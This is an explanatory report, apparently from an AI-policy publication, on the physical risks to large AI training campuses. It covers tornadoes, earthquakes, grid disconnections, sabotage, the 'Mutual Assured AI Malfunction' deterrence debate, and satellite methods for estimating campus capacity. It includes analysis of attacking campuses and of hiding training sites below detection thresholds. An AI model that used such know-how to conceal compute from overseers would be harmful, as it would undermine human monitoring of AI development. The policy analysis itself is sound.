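The world makes enough chips to replace those in a campus. At the growth rates Epoch AI expected for 2026, the industry would add the equivalent of 1.3 to 2.5 million H100 chips a month, enough to match New Carlisle's capacity in 10 to 20 days. But other customers have already ordered most of those chips, so the campus's owner would need a chipmaker to move it up the queue or another buyer to give up its place.

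### Storms, floods and earthquakes

Tornadoes are a hazard at all of the largest sites. The table combines each state's area with its average number of tornadoes a year from 1991 to 2010, as recorded by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The table also includes Hyperion, which Meta is still building.

| Campus | Tornadoes a year in the state | Per 10,000 square miles | Other main hazards |
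|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 26 | 6.2 | Earthquake |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 22 | 6.0 | Hail, snow and ice |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 155 | 5.8 | Hail, winter power shortages |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 30 | 5.0 | Remnants of hurricanes |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 19 | 4.2 | Hail, windstorms |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 37 | 7.1 | Hurricane, flood |

Texas has by far the most tornadoes, but for its size it has no more than Indiana. The chance that one touches a particular campus is roughly:

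Annual chance = tornadoes per square mile × (path length × campus width + campus area)

For a campus one mile square in Indiana and a typical tornado path of four miles, the chance of a hit is 0.0006 × (4 × 1 + 1), or 0.3 percent a year. The chance that a tornado touches any of the five largest campuses is a little over 1 percent a year. Only about a tenth of US tornadoes are strong enough to tear the roof off a well-built house, and tornadoes are usually narrow enough to miss most of a large campus. A tornado is therefore more likely to destroy a building or some outdoor cooling equipment than a whole site.

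An earthquake near Memphis could do wider damage. The US Geological Survey has estimated a 25 to 40 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the nearby New Madrid seismic zone within 50 years, and a 7 to 10 percent chance of a repeat of the great earthquakes of 1811 and 1812. Over five years, about the working life of a chip, the first chance is 3 to 5 percent and the second is about 1 percent. A magnitude 6 earthquake elsewhere in the zone might do little harm in Memphis, but a repeat of 1811 could damage both Colossus campuses at once, along with the gas and power lines that supply them.

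Hyperion is more than 150 miles from the Gulf coast, so hurricanes would normally weaken before reaching it. Flooding and damaged power lines are the larger concerns. Hurricane Ida disabled all eight transmission lines into New Orleans in 2021, and some customers in the region waited weeks for power. Federal flood maps mark land with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Over the 15 years of Meta's power contract with Entergy, a site on such land would have at least a 14 percent chance of flooding, unless the developer raised the ground or built other defenses.

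Winter weather is the most likely cause of an outage lasting days. During a freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 MW of demand. It had ordered smaller cuts in 2011. Texas has since required power plants to prepare for cold, but a 2025 state law lets the operator disconnect new large customers in an emergency. The Abilene campus's 360 MW gas plant could keep part of the site running only if gas kept flowing, and the 2021 freeze also interrupted gas supplies.

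Weather has also delayed construction. The Wall Street Journal reported that rain and wind in the summer of 2025 held up work for about 60 days at a site in Denton, Texas, where CoreWeave was preparing a cluster for OpenAI. Operators rarely publish details of weather damage at operating sites, so some stoppages probably go unreported.

### When data centers drop off the grid

A grid fault, such as a short circuit or a broken wire, can make many data centers disconnect at once. On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 60 of them in northern Virginia did so, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid under FERC's supervision, investigated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how about 1,500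 MW of demand disappeared:

1. Equipment on a transmission line failed and caused a short circuit, which briefly lowered the voltage nearby.
2. Breakers disconnected the line and then automatically tried to reconnect it. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip, for a total of six in 82 seconds.
3. Data centers switched to backup power, as their designers intended. Most battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
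4. Some sites also had controls that count dips. Once the count reached a set number, these sites stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

About 1,260 MW, most of the lost demand, disconnected from the grid when those controls acted and stayed off for hours. The data centers kept working, but power plants were suddenly producing more electricity than customers were using, so the grid's frequency and voltage rose. Operators had to bring the voltage down, but NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, which is less alarming than the Data Center Dynamics headline suggests.

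Later drops have been larger. Another 1.8 GW of data centers went offline in northern Virginia in February 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On July 22, 2026, about 3.8 GW moved to backup power, the largest such event PJM has experienced.

According to a presentation by PJM and the local utility, Dominion (Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*), the July 2026 event began when a conductor came loose, apparently because poorly tightened bolts had let a connection overheat. Almost 3,000 MW of demand left the grid, which raised the voltage and caused about 1,100 MW more to leave. Customers returned within 30 minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

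These events involved many separate data centers, but a single training campus could soon cause a drop of similar size. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is planned to draw up to 2,263 MW, more than all the demand that was lost in July 2024. The same drop would matter more in Texas, whose separate grid is much smaller than the one serving the eastern states.

Training also makes demand less steady. Meta found that a site's power use can change almost instantly by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips pause together to exchange corrections or save a checkpoint. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists rapid swings like these and sudden disconnections among the reasons for its strongest type of alert.

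NERC issued that alert on May 4, 2026. It was only the third at that level in the organization's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), set out seven actions for grid companies, including testing data centers before connecting them, recording how they behave during faults and setting up direct communication with their operators. Grid companies had to reply by August 3, but faced no penalty for failing to act.

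On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*, 2026). The August drafts cover data centers of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Meier, *NERC Computational Load Update*, 2026). Owners would have to tell grid planners how their equipment responds to disturbances, install recorders and follow operating instructions. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

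This first set of NERC standards was not intended to set how deep or long a dip data centers must withstand without disconnecting. Wharton expects a minimum requirement in 2027. Texas has had its own requirements since August 1, 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer. Savalia wants data center companies to coordinate their settings with utilities and stop using controls that keep a site off the grid for hours. Some of this only requires adjusting settings, but some requires design changes that would take years, and some existing equipment can't meet such requirements.

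### Why some campuses have less backup power

Cloud data centers usually have batteries and generators because their customers expect uninterrupted service. A training run can restart from a checkpoint, so its owner may decide that backup power isn't worth the money.

Microsoft chose to do without on-site generators, battery backup and duplicate power connections for the AI chips at Fairwater Atlanta. In November 2025, it said the local grid was reliable enough to allow this, and that it could open the site sooner as a result. It expected 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the cost of a 99.9 percent design, which allows almost nine hours.

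A rough calculation supports the decision. At $14 million a day, nine hours without power would cost the owner of a gigawatt campus about $5 million in idle equipment. If batteries and generators cost $500 per kilowatt, or $500 million in total, they would have to prevent about 35 days of outages to pay for themselves.

The case is weaker if a campus also serves users, since an outage could lose customers as well as computing time. An owner can reduce that loss by sending requests to another site with spare chips. Microsoft still uses some on-site energy storage in Atlanta, along with software and chip settings that smooth the swings in power demand from training.

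### Sabotage and intrusion

Successful sabotage of US data centers has been rare. Mission Critical Magazine's *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space* counts five reported cases of physical sabotage or equipment theft at data centers between 2006 and 2016. That record predates the giant AI campuses and the public opposition to them, so it probably understates the current risk. In 2021, a court sentenced a Texas man to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. The FBI had arrested him before he could act.

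In 2022, gunmen damaged two North Carolina substations and left about 45,000 customers without power for several days (Stein, 2026, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*). In 2024, the FBI stopped a man in Tennessee who planned to attack a substation with a drone carrying explosives. A similar attack on a substation that supplies a campus could cause a long outage there without destroying any chips.

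A foreign drone strike on US soil is much less likely than one in a war zone. Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026), written soon after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites, calls the chance "extremely low but not impossible" and notes that data center operators can't legally install anti-aircraft missiles. Operators would depend on the government to defend them against such an attack.

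Intruders can also reach a campus through its networks. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that US agencies have warned of state-sponsored groups gaining access to critical-infrastructure networks to prepare for future attacks. The law firm considers data centers attractive targets because they hold sensitive data and export-controlled chips and rely on computerized control systems. It advises developers to address these risks at every stage of a project. Some operators are reviewing their security and continuity plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

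Federal physical-security rules are much stricter for parts of the power system than for data centers. Nuclear plants must have armed guards and test them in mock attacks. Owners of the most important transmission substations must assess the threat of physical attack and have an outside party review their security plans. No comparable federal rule covers commercial data centers, even those that buy electricity from a nuclear plant, as Amazon's Pennsylvania sites do. NERC's draft standards deal with electrical behavior and communication. In August, one of its working groups was passing the question of security standards to another group, according to Meier.

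Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leading on cybersecurity. This proposal is broader than the physical protection that Rajic urged, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The designation would give the sector access to federal security resources, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). But CISA is cutting its services for critical infrastructure (Alger, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*), so the designation might bring little practical help without new money.

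Local police are likely to arrive first in an emergency, and many of the largest sites are near small towns whose police have never had to protect anything comparable. Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs should take part in planning, and that the industry should support their preparation and training. That support would cost little compared with a $38 billion campus.

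Stein, an investor, favors spreading capacity over several sites. A company that split a gigawatt campus into ten equal sites would lose only a tenth of its capacity if an attacker destroyed one, but it would have to guard ten sites and secure ten power supplies. Spreading out would also limit losses from tornadoes and earthquakes.

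## Would the threat of sabotage deter a race between states?

The threat of sabotage might slow a race between the United States and China to build superintelligent AI, but it probably would not stop one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that such threats could restrain both countries, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It works best if AI projects are easy to find and damage, as the largest campuses are. By a rough calculation, however, destroying the five largest campuses would set frontier developers back only two or three months.

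### How the theory works

The argument has four premises:

1. **Threat.** A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, might build weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival in either case.
2. **Detection.** Rivals could find out about the project in time, by spying on the developers and tracking their chips and data centers.
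3. **Sabotage.** Rivals could disable the project. They might begin by secretly interfering with training runs and move up to cyberattacks and then missile strikes.
4. **Restraint.** Each state knows that its rivals could do this, so it doesn't try to get far ahead.

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would attack first, before its rival finished its AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to US efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

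States would fear a rival's superintelligence wherever its chips were, but a project is much easier to detect and sabotage if its chips are at a few large sites. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Restraint depends indirectly on concentration, because a state that could move its project to hidden sites would have less to fear from continuing it.

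The theory's proponents therefore want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. They recommend building data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, as Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). They also want states to avoid fortifying sites in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, to tell each other what would provoke an attack, and to agree on inspections.

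Some campuses fit this advice poorly. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a large city. Many campuses also use the same chips for research and for serving users, so an attacker could not easily disable a dangerous project without disrupting ordinary services.

### Whether a rival's lead would seem so dangerous

Some critics doubt that losing the race would threaten a nuclear power's survival. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike. The defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks and add other ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker could never test its plan in real conditions.

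China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Karl Mueller, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggests in the same collection that Chinese leaders could copy American advances and try to put them to better use. They would then want to spy on US developers, and sabotage would hurt their plans. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could probably steal a finished model, which would keep the gap between the two countries small.

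Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this is unlikely to produce a sudden victory. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and he expects that new weapons and discoveries would still take years to test and manufacture.

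Leaders will act on what they believe about AI, as Mueller stresses, so they could start a war over a superweapon that was never going to work. But if China's leaders don't believe superintelligence is coming, they won't threaten anyone over it.

### Red lines that are hard to see

To carry out its threat, a state has to know when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest fully automated AI research as one red line. They expect such research to take months to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

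David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that developers approach this line gradually. They could keep automating a little more of their work without ever giving a rival a clear reason to attack. AI-run R&D work took about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and a rival would have to decide whether 30 percent or 60 percent was too much. Satellite images of a campus would not show the percentage.

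Arnold adds that a state can learn little about progress in software by counting chips and data centers. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A spy who watched only the gigawatt campuses could also miss a training run as large as most of Anthropic's in 2026, because a 19-megawatt site could finish one in three months.

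A state could also sabotage a project that it mistakes for a dash to superintelligence. Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States making this mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise red line. US generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the claim that vague threats never deter. But a country may not know when a rival has automated its research, whereas it would know if its own power grid had failed.

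They also say that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. Abecassis sees this argument as circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. States could get around this by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail and would give the other side good reason to resist.

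### How long sabotage would delay a project

Covert attacks on a training run would probably delay a developer only slightly. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong. He also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

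Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning, because large training runs fail every few hours anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim doesn't know who did it. But the victim still needs to realize that it was sabotage.

Destroying campuses would do more damage. If a developer's compute grows by a steady factor each year, losing part of it returns the developer to the amount it had some months earlier:

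Delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The five largest campuses supply at most 20 to 26 percent of the five frontier developers' compute, assuming their compute grew three- to fourfold in 2026. Losing all five campuses would therefore set the developers back two to three months. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts sabotage as effective if it delays US development by at least six months. A delay that long would require destroying 42 to 50 percent of the developers' compute. An attacker would have to hit the five largest campuses and another 20 to 60 sites of average size, or fewer if it chose larger ones.

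The calculation assumes that the developers keep adding chips elsewhere at the same rate. An attack that also destroyed power plants or chip factories could cause a longer delay, and a government could shorten the delay by giving developers chips that other companies were using. A single company could lose much more than the average. SpaceXAI had nine-tenths of its compute around Memphis at the end of 2025, and losing it would set the company back 20 months if its compute grew fourfold a year.

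Mazarr, who also works at RAND, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Causing a six-month delay might take only dozens of hits, but that would still be a major attack on another nuclear power.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage would push a rival toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. They don't claim that sabotage must prevent superintelligence altogether, but they hope to gain some years in which states could set up a system of checks. Their case is stronger if a delay of several months is enough to set up those checks, or if threats alone make the other side negotiate. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* also favors deterrence as a way to slow a race, but finds it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently.

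### The risk of a wider war

Delaney ranks attacks by severity. Cyberattacks are at the bottom, followed by deniable sabotage (such as hiring criminals to cut a campus's fiber-optic cables), assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes. Nuclear attacks are at the top, including explosions high in the atmosphere that could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. The more severe the method, the much less likely China is to use it. The attacks most likely to cause a long delay are also the most likely to start a war, so a state may not dare to use them.

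Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Iran, the target in Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Better security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so nervously that it could easily misread what it sees.

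Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to attack whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. They think a known sequence of small steps, starting with minor sabotage, would give a rival time to back down. This could help if both sides understood the steps the same way, though it would help less in a crisis where one side believed it had only weeks to act.

Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out effective sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

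0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = about 25 percent

These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

### Whether campuses should be easy to attack

RAND researchers mostly recommend the opposite of what MAIM requires. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and to exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. By his reasoning, a few exposed campuses are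 dangerous because they give a rival a reason to strike first.

Concentrating compute in a few campuses makes a threat of sabotage more believable, since an attacker has fewer sites to hit. For the same reason, it makes an actual attack more tempting in a crisis. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether states can reassure each other before they panic, and nobody has tested that.

Dispersal also has drawbacks. Mueller notes that owners spend money and lose efficiency on protection before any attack, and that an attacker can choose whichever weak points remain. A state that sees its rival moving chips to hidden sites may also suspect the worst. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralized, and that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data center its rival tried to build.

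Such a threat would be easier to enforce against a whole research program than against one training run. A 19-megawatt site might fit underground, but final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute. To hide its experiments as well, a leading developer would have to conceal several gigawatts. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier than Hendrycks does, when a state makes advanced chips or gathers large amounts of compute in data centers. Those activities are easier to monitor than automated research, but with a line that early, states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

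### The evidence from 2026

The attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia took place in wars that had already begun, and there is no public evidence that any attacker was trying to stop a frontier training project. Mueller anticipated this in 2025, writing that countries might attack AI sites in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Ukraine's strikes on Yandex to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is so far behind.

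The attacks support the premise that states can disable data centers, at least when the sites are within range of an enemy's drones. They provide less evidence about escalation. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine hit sites on its territory, but the two countries had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so a few more drone strikes changed little. A Chinese missile attack on Indiana, by contrast, would start a war between nuclear powers.

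Vulnerability did not deter Russia, which attacked Ukrainian data centers even though Ukrainian drones could reach its own. This is only a loose comparison, because neither side was trying to prevent superintelligence.

No publicly known attack has hit a frontier campus in the United States, and American developers have kept building larger ones. This doesn't show that MAIM has failed. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing expects an imminent strategic defeat, and without that fear neither has much reason to threaten the other's campuses. Covert sabotage may also have happened, and the victims may have mistaken it for ordinary faults or kept it quiet.

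Iran's threat against Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned campus, comes closest to the situation the theory describes. But Iran did not demand that anyone slow down AI development. If the reported review of the project leads OpenAI to build elsewhere, the threat's main effect will have been to move a campus out of Iran's range.

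## What can outsiders see of a campus, and what stays hidden?

Outsiders can find a gigawatt campus, follow its construction and estimate its electrical capacity, usually to within a factor of 1.4. They can't see who is using its chips, whether those chips are training a model or serving users, or how capable the model is. Governments can also use electricity records and secret sources, but a state that controls its own power grid might still be able to hide a site large enough to train a frontier model.

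### From cleared land to a chip count

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of individual campuses. Its researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, permits or social media. For example, after reading in The New York Times about new Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of Madison County and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. They sometimes find one site while studying another, as when a search for parts of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

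From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together set it apart:

- cooling units, which appear as boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row beside the building
- a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered with electrical equipment

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels covering 30 centimeters or less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Almost anyone can afford that, including people who mean harm, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who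 included satellite imagery of Stargate UAE in a threat.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

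The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

One building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives the towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

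144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which confirms the size of the equipment but not how much of it Google was using.

Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit that lists how many backup generators it will install and how large they are. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Backup capacity is often close to a site's peak power, so outsiders can use it to estimate that peak. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest campuses have much less backup than they would need to keep everything running.

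Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power at Abilene, drawn from direct reports, cooling equipment and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Across eight buildings, the range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW, so the choice of estimate could still change the total by about 400 MW.

The last step is to infer which chips the building contains. If the owner hasn't disclosed them, the researchers look up which chips it was buying about three months before the building opened. They assume Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft building that opened in spring 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google building that opened in early 2026. A wrong guess about the chips can affect the estimate of computing capacity more than miscounting a fan. For example, the newer chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2 provide about 60 percent more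 computing capacity per megawatt than those at Colossus 1.

### How far off the estimates can be

If an estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4, a campus listed at 1,000 MW probably has between about 710 and 1,400 MW, with a one in five chance that the true figure is outside that range. The cooling model has done better than this in tests. In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. Where it compared the model's results with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. However, the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it could be less accurate at sites outside that data.

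Its worst known error came at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. The researchers mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. The unrealistic figure exposed this mistake, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed.

The cooling model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. Epoch AI also misses many sites below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and could add up to a lot of compute.

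Images are better for checking a company's account of its progress. In April 2025, Khazna, a data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had completed the steel structures at its 100 MW Ajman site. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also pushed back its target for the first phase from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

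Aerial photographs have also revealed that a campus exceeded its permit limits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines, and by then xAI had approval to run 15 permanent ones.

An ordinary image shows that equipment exists, but usually not whether it is running. Infrared cameras can help show whether it is. The news outlet Floodlight flew a thermal drone over xAI's site in Mississippi and found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Satellites are starting to provide similar evidence. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal imagery, says its 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, reveals activity in the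 cooling systems and substations. But heat is limited evidence of what a data center is used for, since a bitcoin mine gives off heat much as an AI data center does.

### A test in Inner Mongolia

The method gets harder to apply outside the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to one of China's largest AI sites. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling equipment to support 286 MW of IT power.

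Subtle signs in satellite images suggested that three of the four buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, moving fan blades leave colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips by assuming that Huawei installs its own chips about four months after recording them as sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the less powerful 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e. That was about 7 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's capacity at the time, and 5.5 percent of the higher estimate for the end of November.

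The researchers had less paperwork than they would have had in the United States. The fourth building passed a completion filing in September, according to a local government notice, and they added three months for installing servers to estimate when it would open. They also relied on a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone, were in use. Multiplying 286 MW by 76 percent gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI projects for the four buildings in December. If Huawei's own buildings are full, the campus has about a third more power and compute than the estimate.

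The 90 percent interval for Horinger is therefore wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the upper end is only 13 percent of the earlier figure for Colossus 2, so Horinger still seems to be far behind. It is less certain that China has nothing much bigger. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they could have missed a large site outside those hubs.

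### What no picture shows

Often, only the two companies involved know who uses a campus. Epoch AI could measure the fans at one campus but had to guess who was using the chips. Its *Google Omaha* estimates the campus at 237 MW and 199,000 H100e, and lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a site does AI work at all. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The Horinger study suggests this is too pessimistic, because dense cooling distinguished the likely AI buildings from their neighbors. But dense cooling can also be a sign of cryptocurrency mining. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a government count of 137 US mining sites with a combined capacity of more than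 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW.

Training and inference can use the same chips, so they look identical from above. Their electricity use differs, because chips in a training run work and pause together. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites an October 2026 study by Tom Kimpson and colleagues, who found that an observer can tell the two apart by the rhythm of a facility's power draw. The observer would need frequent readings from the site's meter or the grid nearby, which a satellite that passes overhead occasionally can't provide. A campus that trains models and serves users at the same time could produce a mixed signal.

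An outsider with perfect power data still could not tell what a developer is training or how capable the model will be. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on one index of capabilities, although it probably took less compute to train. A rival that watched only the largest clusters would have expected GPT-4.5 to score higher.

A training run can also be too small to notice inside a known campus. A run of 10^26 operations spread over 90 days needs about 19 MW of IT power, or 1.5 percent of Colossus 2's IT power. Outside estimates of the campus's power could be off by hundreds of megawatts.

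### What governments can add

Governments can buy the same images as everyone else, take better ones, and use sources that the public doesn't have. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests monitoring energy use, either with measuring devices or with grid data obtained by spying. Customs records could reveal shipments of key components, and rewards or legal protection could encourage whistleblowers. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan its visits.

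A government can ask the companies involved about a campus in its own country. The utility knows how much electricity the campus uses, the chipmaker knows what it sold to the owner, and the developer knows what it is training. Some of this is already public. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus 1 and had asked for another 150 MW. Whether a government can demand the rest depends on its reporting laws. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

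Intercepting a campus's communications would probably reveal little about its training. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run, in which chips exchange corrections to the model, stays on the site's internal network. A well-placed employee could tell a foreign government much more, including how well the model performs.

### Could a large site stay secret?

An undeclared site becomes much harder to find below about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They describe how the visible signs fade as sites get smaller:

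| Capacity (H100e) | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10 MW detection threshold comes from one experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones, so 10 MW is not a firm lower limit.

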